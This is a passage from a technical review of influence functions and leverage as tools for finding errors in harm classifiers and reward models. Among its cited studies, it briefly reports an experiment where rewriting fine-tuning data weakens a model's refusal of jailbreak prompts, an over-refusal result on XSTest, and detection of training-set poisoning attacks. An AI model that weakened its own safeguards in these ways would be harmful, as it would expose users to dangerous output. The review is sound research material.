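Influence functions had a poor record on deep networks before 2025. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) cite a finding by Basu and colleagues (2020) that the estimates become more fragile as networks grow, and they report a failure of their own. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other. They then estimated each example's influence on the loss on a related dataset and kept only the examples estimated to help, about 40% of the total. Accuracy on the related dataset was much lower than with random subsets. Keeping only the examples estimated to harm caused a similar drop, while examples from the middle of the ranking did as well as random ones or slightly better. Kocijan and Bowman could not explain this. The estimates clearly carried some information, since noise would have matched random selection, but their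 sign was useless for choosing data.

Bae and colleagues (2022) explained part of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. For a network that has not converged, the damped formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which starts from the trained model, so an estimate can be right about that response and wrong about retraining from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* interprets its influence scores this way, as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, then retrains to see whether the sentences matter. In a more favourable theoretical result, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, under certain assumptions, the classical formula is the limit of following a long training run step by step, even when the loss has no single minimum.

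The best-known negative result for language models is from Li and colleagues (2025). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites it among recent findings that deleting or upweighting influential examples often has little advantage over doing the same to random ones. Li and colleagues also estimated influence from the similarity of the model's internal representations, but this is not a general solution, because Yu and colleagues found it weak in every setting of their retrieval test.

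### Noise from retraining

Training involves random choices, including the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If someone removes a training example, retrains a harm classifier with a new random seed, and finds that its score on a post has changed, the new seed alone may have caused the change.

The effect of one example is usually small compared with this noise. Suppose the log-odds for a post vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example shifts them by 0.001 on average. Comparing n runs with the example and n runs without it gives a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/n). Even with 200 runs on each side, the standard error is 0.001, as large as the effect.

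Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a draw from a distribution, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed from the training data. This includes changes other than a shift in the average. In a small regression problem, they found a point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A leave-one-out test based only on the average would have rated another point as more important.

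Like retraining, the estimates are noisy. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the training data was reshuffled. In one comparison, the first example of a class scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

Some researchers hold the random choices in training fixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* kept the order of the data the same across runs, which makes small effects easier to see but measures them for one order only. Others average over seeds, as Yu and colleagues did with eight retraining runs in one test. The average is more relevant to labelling, because a developer who buys new labels will train a new model with a different order of examples. The developer could reasonably be more confident in flagging a label as suspect if it ranked high in several models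 trained with different seeds.

### Why groups behave differently from single examples

The nine posts with the same slur can be worked through in numbers. Suppose k posts contain the slur, each with a target score of 1, and training fits one parameter θ for the slur by minimising

½k(1 − θ)² + ½θ²

The second term is a penalty that keeps θ small. With k posts, the solution is θ = k/(k + 1), so nine posts give 0.9. Removing one post lowers θ to 8/9, a change of −0.011, which is close to the influence estimate of −0.01. Removing all nine lowers θ to 0, a change of −0.9, but the nine separate estimates add up to only −0.09, a tenth of the actual change.

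With a single post, θ is 0.5, and the formula gives an estimated change of −0.25 if the post is removed. So the lone post has 25 times as much estimated influence as each of the nine, although the classifier's score is much better supported when there are nine. A developer who took small individual influences as a sign of weak support would send the wrong output to the labellers.

The linear datamodelling score rarely reveals this error, because all nine posts are missing from only about one subset in 500 when each post has a 50% chance of being included.

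Yu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model from 2026, on invented facts and varying the number of documents that stated each fact. In one task, each fact was a new function that always returned the same value. With N documents per fact, recall was the share of them that a method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK. Adding documents that had the same wording as the test question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. In a harder task, with rules for sorting objects, no gradient method had recall above 0.32.

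Using log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring words avoided much of this loss, raising average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Log-odds probably help because they offset the way repetition shrinks the gradients, which in the slur example fall from 0.5 with one post to 0.1 with nine.

Large groups are easier to test because their effects stand out from the seed noise. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained five language models of about 67 million parameters on sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked the sentences by influence, excluded those that contained the construction itself, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these sentences, retrained from scratch and tested the model on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. As a control, they removed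 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more in all 75 combinations of phenomenon and model, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing those chosen for another phenomenon. This is strong evidence that influence can identify a group of sentences that matters, but weaker evidence about any single sentence, because many of the 60,000 could be irrelevant without changing the result. The largest falls also generally came from phenomena that the models had barely learned.

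### Finding known source examples

Sindlinger and colleagues built the most careful retrieval test so far, in November 2026. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained a second set on the same text without any sentence that had a particular property. The property was either one of four grammatical constructions or a fact about two named things. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences were the likely source of the answer. For each item, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct and incorrect versions, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

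As a baseline they used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

| Property | Best result for influence (share of top ten) | BM25 compared with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Worse |
| Order of question words ("Which girls ran?") | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | At most 51% | Worse |
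| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This supports keeping some curvature in the estimate. The results come from one seed and depend on knowing which version of each item is correct. For reflexives and words that need a negative, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training sentences.

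Precision can be low here even when the estimate is right. For facts in Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both of the things the fact links, such as Paris and France, and Sindlinger and colleagues counted only these as correct. Another 66% mentioned only one of the two. But when they removed the sentences that linked the two things, accuracy on facts the corpus supported fell by less than 4 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned most of those facts from other text as well.

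The removal experiments on grammar support the same conclusion. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, five phenomena had at least 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. Removing 60,000 of those sentences did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked the construction, all of which a strict retrieval test would have counted as errors. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest also did less damage than removing the influential ones. Word matching can therefore score best on a retrieval test, as it did for reflexives, by finding sentences that the model doesn't need.

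Yu and colleagues suggest why published benchmarks disagree about whether BM25 beats influence. The benchmarks differ in their training text, questions and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference causes the disagreement. In their test, BM25 did well because invented names appeared in both the questions and the source documents. BM25 would often lack such a clue when applied to a harm classifier, since two threats can share no words.

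They also tested whether better retrieval meant better intervention by removing the top-ranked documents for a benchmark of real facts and retraining. At the largest removal size, removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest reduced accuracy by 30% with the usual loss and by 46% with log-odds and the top-word rule. For TRAK, log-odds alone increased the reduction from 8% to 40%. Selecting the top words made little difference here, so its earlier benefit may be specific to the invented facts.

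### Errors in methods that follow the training run

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately methods that follow the training run estimate an example's influence. They measured the true effect by removing the example from the one update that used it, repeating the rest of the run exactly, and recording the change in the final loss. This test is narrower than ordinary leave-one-out retraining, and it avoids noise from random seeds.

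The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for AdamW, and the table gives its Spearman correlation with the true effects.

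| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each update as linear. The error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps go further from the point where the linear approximation holds. It also grew with the number of steps left in the run, because errors accumulate. In small image models, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect for examples that the model saw close to the end of training. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that needs no retraining,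 and its correlation with the true error in those models was 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use a similar estimate to set aside scores that are likely to be wrong.

Harm classifiers and reward models often come from short fine-tuning runs on small datasets, conditions that favour accurate influence estimates. But estimates for fine-tuned models can still be inaccurate. The Llama model in the table was also fine-tuned, and at the highest of its three learning rates the corrected method reached only 0.28.

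### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The influence formula describes changes in weight, so it should predict the effects of deletion and upweighting best. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this in September 2026 on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers ranked each model's fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstention examples and selected equal numbers from both ends of the ranking, usually 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the models with those examples deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten. Rewriting kept the question and replaced the response with either an abstention or an attempt to answer.

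Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, some in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and rewriting influential examples generally had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones.

The researchers then tested how the model OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. On a benchmark of harmful jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, the unmodified model scored 0.792, and deleting the examples at either end of the ranking gave 0.784. Rewriting the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal, so that their responses refused, raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. Rewriting in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.334, but random examples did almost as much, at 0.346. On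 another benchmark, HarmBench, choosing examples by influence made more difference to this second kind of rewriting (0.416, against 0.631 for random examples). The rewriting that increased refusal also lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252, because the model now refused too readily.

Correcting a label is also a kind of rewriting, since the input stays and the target changes. Logistic regression shows why correction can matter far more than deletion. If the model gives a text with features x a probability q of being harmful, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − q)x under the label "harmful" and qx under the label "safe". Correcting a wrong "harmful" label therefore changes the gradient by x, whatever q is, while deleting the example changes it by (1 − q)x. If the model has nearly memorised the wrong label, so that q = 0.95, deletion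 changes the gradient by only 0.05x, and correction changes it by 20 times as much.

Ordinary influence scores estimate the effect of deleting an example, so they can badly understate the effect of correcting its label. Relabelling influential examples may therefore still help even when deleting them has little effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* provides some direct evidence for this in language models. When the researchers rewrote the supposedly harmful examples as abstentions and recalculated their influence on the same trained model, the estimates changed sign.

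### Whether different methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings from different families of methods had little correlation, and this held across models and datasets. Whether an example ranks near the top therefore depends heavily on the kind of method used. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their results cannot show which method was right.

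Even gradient similarity and the version with the Hessian had a negligible average rank correlation, but scores from one predicted fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low correlation does not necessarily rule out substituting one method for another.

That conclusion calls for caution because the prediction test fits a separate direction for each test input, so a completely reversed ranking would count as completely predictable. An accuracy of 75% on one input means that the two methods ordered either about 75% or about 25% of the pairs the same way. If the average correlation is still close to zero, the two rankings probably matched on some inputs and were reversed on others. A developer looking for harmful labels would find the most helpful ones at the top of a reversed ranking.

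### What labelling needs from an estimate

An influence ranking can help a developer find wrong labels if it puts them nearer the top than chance would, even if it doesn't show how far the loss would move on retraining. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong labels are both normally distributed, with wrong labels scoring one standard deviation higher on average. The correlation between a label's score and whether it is wrong is then only about 0.21, but people who checked the 500 highest-scoring labels would find about 114 of the wrong ones, compared with 25 in a random 500. Tests on mislabelled toxic text and on biased preference labels use influence this way.

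To choose new inputs from a pool, the proposal ranks outputs against each other by their support. Nearly all the tests above measure how well a method ranks training examples for one output or one behaviour at a time, so they give no direct evidence that influence estimates are accurate enough to compare outputs. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, and precision and recall depend only on which examples come first. If a method doubled every influence estimate for one output and halved every estimate for another, none of these measures would change, but the comparison of the two outputs' support could be reversed.

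The models in the retraining tests are also much smaller than the largest deployed models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, but retraining took too much compute for models of 1 billion parameters or more, so the researchers measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, the methods whose top-ranked examples agreed best with EK-FAC's also tended to have the best linear datamodelling scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That justifies the substitute for GPT-2, but if EK-FAC's estimates are wrong in a 32-billion-parameter model, a method could score well by reproducing its errors.

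Influence estimates are easier to check on safety models than on the largest language models. Min and colleagues trained their reward model on 15,000 preference pairs, and a developer could plausibly train on 100 random subsets of a dataset that size and compute the linear datamodelling score for the actual model in use. But when a training set is small, a model can have far more parameters than examples, and leverages can then be high. High leverages make the estimates too small. The estimates keep their order if the leverages are similar, but the order can change if they vary, as it did in the one-parameter model.

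## Measuring how much training data supports an output

For each input, an influence method gives a separate number for every training example, but a developer choosing which inputs to label needs a single measure of support. With 15,000 training examples and a pool of 500,000 inputs, the developer would have to reduce 7.5 billion influence estimates to 500,000 measures. The developer could summarise the estimates for each input, or skip them and measure how well the training inputs cover the new one.

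### Summarising the influence estimates

Let f be the log-odds a model assigns to its own answer, and let sᵢ be the estimated change in f if the training set gained one more copy of example i. A positive sᵢ means that the example supports the answer. The obvious summaries are

total absolute influence = Σ|sᵢ|

effective number of examples = (Σ|sᵢ|)² / Σsᵢ²

balance = Σsᵢ / Σ|sᵢ|

The effective number measures how concentrated the influence is. Four examples with equal influence give an effective number of 4, but four with influences of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. The balance is 1 if every example supports the answer, −1 if every example opposes it, and 0 if the supporting and opposing influence are equal.

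Total absolute influence measures how much the output would change if the training data changed, not how much of the data supports the output. In the previous section's one-parameter model of a slur, the total is 0 when no post contains the slur, 0.25 with one post, 0.09 with nine and 0.01 with a hundred. A total near zero can therefore mean that the output has no support or a lot of support.

The effective number is correct for those posts, at 1, 9 and 100, but small errors in the estimates can inflate it. Suppose ten examples have an influence of 1, and noise gives another 10,000 irrelevant examples an influence of 0.01 each. The effective number is then 1,100. Ignoring small influences would prevent this, but the developer would have to choose a cut-off.

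A more basic problem is that the balance can be 0 even when most labels agree. Suppose 100 near-identical posts have 90 "harmful" labels and 10 "safe" ones, and the classifier has learned to score them 0.9. Each harmful label pulls the score up with a weight of 0.1, and each safe label pulls it down with a weight of 0.9. Both sides total 9, so the balance is 0. The training gradients add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss, so the balance is 0 for every output of any model at that minimum, unless training also penalises large parameters. Replacing the loss with log-odds in the training gradients, as Yu and colleagues did to find source documents, gives all 100 labels the same weight. The balance is then (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, and it would be 0 only if the labels were evenly split.

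### Leverage

Leverage measures how unusual an input is compared with the training inputs. For a linear model with features x,

leverage = xᵀH⁻¹x

where H is now the curvature of the total training loss, not the average. For a neural network, the gradient of f takes the place of x.

Suppose a harm classifier has one feature for a common threat and another for a rare one. The training set has 100 posts with only the first feature and 1 post with only the second, all labeled "harmful". Under a squared-error loss, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new post with the common threat has a leverage of 1/100, and a new post with the rare threat has a leverage of 1. The classifier fits every label exactly by giving both features a weight of 1, so it gives the two new posts the same high score. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks them equally, even though their leverages differ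 by a factor of 100.

*Daunce* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) relates leverage to influence in linear regression. The influence of example i on example j is proportional to xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ multiplied by both examples' prediction errors. Making i and j the same input and dropping the errors leaves the leverage, xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. Only the errors depend on labels, so a developer can compute leverage for an unlabelled input.

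In the slur model, H includes the penalty on θ, so leverage is 1/(k + 1) for k posts.

| Posts containing the slur | Total absolute influence | Effective number | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

Of the three measures, only leverage gives a sensible value when there are no relevant examples. However, like the effective number, it counts 100 copies of one post as 100 examples.

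In logistic models, the curvature weights each training example by p(1 − p), which can make leverage a poor measure of support. If the model scores 100 similar posts at 0.999, their total curvature is only about 0.1 and the leverage of another such post is about 10. A single training post with a score of 0.5 would give a leverage of 4, even though it provides less support. The higher leverage reflects real uncertainty, because 100 posts with the same label don't settle whether the log-odds should be 7 or 10. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures for reward models, drops the weights to save computation. Dropping them also helps measure support, because leverage then depends on how many relevant examples there are and not on how confidently the model fits them.

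### Leverage as predictive variance

Limited training data leave many settings of the parameters almost as plausible as the trained ones. The Laplace approximation describes them with a Gaussian distribution that has its centre at the trained parameters θ* and a covariance of H⁻¹. Close to θ*, the output is roughly linear in the parameters:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ∇fᵀ(θ − θ*)

The first term is constant, so all the variance comes from the second:

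Var(f) ≈ ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f

This quantity is called the leverage. In the example of the two threats, leverages of 0.01 and 1 correspond to standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 in the log-odds. If both posts had log-odds of 2, the classifier would give each a probability of 0.88, but a range of two standard deviations either way would run from 0.86 to 0.90 for the common threat and from 0.50 to 0.98 for the rare one.

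For a large model, researchers usually calculate the variance over only some of the parameters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which covers only the small matrices that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a language model. Laplace-LoRA replaces H with K-FAC curvature plus damping. *RewardUQ* uses only a reward model's last layer.

A preference depends on the difference between two rewards, so the relevant variance is dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. *RewardUQ* instead computes √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for each response, where z is the response's features, and checks whether the two ranges of plausible reward overlap. This can overstate uncertainty about the preference when, for example, both responses contain the same unfamiliar jargon. Both ranges are then wide, even though the jargon has little effect on which response the model prefers.

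### Why confident outputs distort the measures

All of this assumes f is the log-odds. If a developer uses the loss on the model's own answer instead, the factor of 1 − p described earlier makes the gradient at p = 0.999 1/500 of its size at p = 0.5. Every training example then appears to have little influence on a confidently wrong output, even if a few of them caused the error.

Total absolute influence falls by a factor of 500, which makes a confident output look unsupported. Leverage contains the gradient twice, so it falls by a factor of 250,000, which makes the same output look extremely well supported. The effective number and the balance don't change, because the factor cancels. Measuring log-odds removes both distortions.

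Gradient-based influence methods can underestimate the influence of training examples that the model fits well, because those examples have small losses and therefore small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros split new zeros almost evenly between the two classes, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes. The 150 images were clearly responsible, but no standard influence method consistently placed them among the five most influential examples for a new zero. The classifiers had fitted these images so well that their losses were often thousands of times smaller than those of the photographs.

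Scaling every gradient to the same length fixed this and improved one measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) attributes the problem to approximations that give too much weight to gradient size.

### Related measures in the literature

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, proposed a close relative of leverage. They find the directions in which the parameters can move with almost no change in the training loss, and measure how much of the output's gradient lies in those directions:

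score = ‖Uᵀ∇f‖

The columns of U are the flat directions. Leverage divides by the curvature in each direction, so it becomes unstable as the curvature approaches zero. The local ensembles score avoids the division by ignoring the directions that the data constrain and weighting all the flat ones equally. To test it, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. On four small tabular datasets, the correlation between the score and the spread of the networks' predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

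The jackknife, an older method from statistics, uses the spread of the results of leave-one-out retraining as a measure of uncertainty. The infinitesimal jackknife, which *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) derives for neural networks, uses influence estimates instead of retraining. In the notation used here, its variance is

Σsᵢ²

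The jackknife variance agrees with leverage if the training errors are about as large as the model's own probabilities imply, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose 100 posts share a feature and the model is trained with squared-error loss. If the model's errors on these posts are all 1 or −1 because the labels conflict, the jackknife variance is 0.01. If the errors are 0.1 or −0.1, it is 0.0001. Leverage is 0.01 in both cases, so only the jackknife variance reflects the conflict. But for a rare threat with a single training post, the model fits the post exactly, so the error and the jackknife variance are both zero, while leverage is 1.

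*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) also derives the variance of a network's predictions from influence functions. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) uses a more accurate, higher-order version of influence but is limited to fairly small networks or datasets.

Pan and colleagues work in the other direction, from uncertainty to influence. They fine-tune several slightly perturbed copies of a model and record each example's loss under every copy. If the losses of a training example and a test example rise and fall together, the method gives the pair a high influence score:

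influence of i on j = covariance of their losses across the copies

Setting i equal to j gives the variance of one input's loss, which a developer could use to measure support. The developer would have to replace the loss with log-odds, as one variant of the method does, because otherwise confident outputs would show almost no variance.

### Missing, conflicting and misleading examples

Leverage finds outputs that lack relevant training examples. It can't find conflicting examples, because it doesn't use labels, and it generally can't find misleading ones, which taught the model the wrong feature.

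Leverage, effective number and balance can all suggest reasonable support for a wrong answer, as they would for the phrase "all immigrants." in the data of Markov and colleagues. In a simple model with one feature for the phrase, the 21 training examples that contain it would give it a leverage of 1/21, or about 0.05. If training gradients use log-odds, the effective number would be 21 and the balance would be (17 − 4)/21, or about 0.62.

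In principle, there is an exception when the model has separate features for the phrase and for abuse, and all 21 examples have both. With a penalty of 1 on each parameter, as in the slur model, another post with both features has a leverage of about 0.05, but a post with only the phrase has a leverage of 0.51. Its leverage is higher because the training data don't show which feature makes the posts harmful.

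Madras and colleagues tested a similar case with photographs of faces. In one version, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. A network trained to tell men from women was wrong on 98% of the test images that broke this pattern. The researchers then checked how often an image that broke the pattern had a higher local ensembles score than one that followed it. Across four pairs of attributes, this happened 36%, 54%, 52% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is possibly because a network that has learned only to look for glasses has no separate feature for the face, so there is no flat direction for the score to detect.

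A version of the score based on the loss gradient did better on two pairs, at 77% and 68%, but worse than chance on the others. This version takes the smallest score over the possible labels, which is close to zero for any confident prediction. Its results were therefore similar to those from using the network's confidence alone, which scored 74% and 68% on the first two pairs.

| Measure | Missing examples | Conflicting labels | Misleading examples |
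|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute influence | Ambiguous, since plentiful support also gives a low total | Often rises | No |
| Effective number | Yes, unless there are no relevant examples at all | No | Only if a few examples dominate |
| Balance, with log-odds on the training side | No | Yes | No |
| Leverage | Yes | No | Only if a separate feature for the true cause exists |
| Local ensembles | Yes | No | Poor results on faces |
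| Infinitesimal jackknife | Misses a lone example that the model fits exactly | Yes, if the errors are larger than the model expects | No |

Hammoudeh and Lowd studied attacks in which someone plants training data to make a model misclassify particular inputs. For ordinary inputs, many training examples tended to influence the output weakly, while for attacked inputs an unusual number had a strong influence. Their method used this difference to find attacked inputs in image, speech and text models. But a neural network can also learn a rare case correctly from one or two examples, and its output on that case would then depend on a few strong influences. A person would therefore still need to look at any flagged input.

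High leverage does not guarantee that a label would help. *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (Eaton, 2024) makes the same point about disagreement between models, which can be high simply because no model of that kind can fit the input. Selection rules such as the one in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combine the inverse Hessian with an estimate of what the label would improve.

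### Tests on language models and reward models

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) tested whether a simplified leverage could predict wrong answers from four language models. They replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces the leverage to the squared length of the gradient. The area under the ROC curve was 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions, where 0.5 is chance. The quantity p(1 − p), which needs no gradient, scored 0.60 on both. Adding the gradient measure to it raised the score on the misconception questions to 0.63 but made no significant difference on trivia.

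These results are weak evidence against leverage, because the measure tested left out the Hessian. Without it, the common and the rare threat in the earlier example would have the same score, since both gradients have length 1. Grünefeld and colleagues also took the gradient of the probability instead of the log-odds, which multiplies it by p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 this makes the squared gradient about 60,000 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so the measure could hardly flag a confident error. They dropped the Hessian mainly because outsiders, unlike the developer of a safety model, rarely have the model's training data, and curvature estimated from other text can distort the result.

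Other work suggests that gradients can help with confident errors. *Grad Detect* (2026) detected wrong answers from the pattern of gradients across a language model's layers, beating confidence-based methods by 3 to 8 percentage points. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes catching confident errors that uncertainty measures miss by slightly changing the model's internal representation of the input and measuring how much the gradient grows. Neither method measures how an answer depends on training data, so flagging an answer would not show whether training examples were missing or misleading.

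Pan and colleagues tested their method on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by removing the training examples with the highest estimated influence on correct answers and retraining. Accuracy on mathematics fell further than when they chose the examples with a compressed-gradient method, and the same was true of instruction-following for most removal sizes. This supports using the covariance to measure influence, but they did not test whether an input's own variance predicts errors.

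The best evidence for leverage comes from reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its preferences, and then trained a language model to maximise the smaller model's reward. Leverage in the smaller reward model's last layer rose as the two reward models' scores drifted apart. It tracked this gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on a summarisation dataset. However, both leverage and the gap tended to grow during training, so part of the relationship may only reflect the responses moving away from the preference data. A developer choosing what to label needs leverage to distinguish reliable from unreliable scores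 within a single pool, though.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) gave less direct evidence in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with only 70 million parameters and used it to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. When the number of responses became very large, the picks got worse, as judged by a larger reward model, because the small model increasingly chose responses it had overrated. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from each reward reduced this problem considerably, so the overrated responses must often have had high variance.

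*RewardUQ*, the most recent and broadest comparison, tested leverage, two kinds of ensemble and a dropout method on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, using three training sets and a benchmark of preference pairs. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. Leverage did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small output layers beat it on one training set. Leverage worked much better when the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model, probably because a last-layer measure depends on useful features. Whether a prediction counts as confident also depends partly on the gap between the two rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate what leverage adds to ordinary uncertainty.

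There is therefore some evidence that leverage predicts reward-model errors, mostly when combined with the reward itself. None of these tests used a harm classifier. No study cited here tests local ensembles or the infinitesimal jackknife on safety models, and total absolute influence, the effective number and the balance have only been proposed as ways to find a safety model's errors.

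## Choosing inputs to label before their labels are known

Ideally, a developer would estimate how much training on each candidate input would lower the loss on a reference set, then send those with the largest estimated reductions to labellers. But the influence formula requires the candidate's label, which a human has not yet supplied.

Suppose a harm classifier uses logistic regression and gives a candidate with features x a probability p of being harmful. Let y be 1 if the labeller marks it harmful and 0 if safe. The gradient of its loss is (p − y)x, so the estimated benefit of the label, meaning the fall in the reference loss, is proportional to

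benefit = a(p − y), where a = g_refᵀH⁻¹x

The number a is the candidate's relevance to the errors on the reference set, and it does not depend on y. It is positive if lowering the scores of inputs like x would reduce those errors. The label "safe" has a benefit of ap and the label "harmful" has a benefit of −a(1 − p), so "safe" helps and "harmful" hurts when a is positive, and the reverse is true when a is negative.

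### Why the average benefit is zero

An obvious solution is to average the benefit over the two labels, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Take a candidate with p = 0.3. The label is "harmful" with probability 0.3, which makes p − y equal to −0.7, and "safe" with probability 0.7, which makes it 0.3. The average is

0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 + 0.21 = 0

The two terms cancel for every value of p, so every candidate in the pool gets the same score.

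Eaton works through the case of linear regression, where possible labels lie symmetrically around the prediction, and argues that the average is generally zero. Xu and Kazantsev (2019), in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, had already proved this for any classifier trained with the usual loss, with any number of classes and any measure of success on the reference set. The model's probabilities for the possible labels always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average gradient of the loss is the negative of that gradient, so it is zero too. If training also penalises large parameters, the average is the same constant for every input instead of zero, so it still can't be used to rank them.

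The proof concerns the linear estimate, so actual retraining can still produce small differences. When Xu and Kazantsev retrained the model for each possible label and averaged the results, the averages fell in such a narrow range that noise could easily decide the ranking. This is expected, because if the model's probabilities are right, new labels push its scores up and down by amounts that balance. A label does reliably reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but a linear estimate leaves that out.

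### Squaring the influence

Eaton suggests squaring the influence before averaging, so that opposite signs cannot cancel. At p = 0.3 the average of (p − y)² is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is p(1 − p). In general,

expected squared influence = p(1 − p)a²

This is uncertainty sampling weighted by relevance. A string of random characters may score 0.5, but if it has nothing in common with the reference set, a is close to zero and the string ranks near the bottom. The same formula applies to a preference pair, with x replaced by the gradient of the difference in rewards.

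A developer can square the total influence on the reference set, or square the influence on each reference example and add the squares. If a candidate would raise the loss on one reference example by 1 and lower it on another by 1, the squared total is 0 and the sum of squares is 2. The squared total needs one product with the inverse Hessian for the whole pool, while the sum of squares needs one for every reference example.

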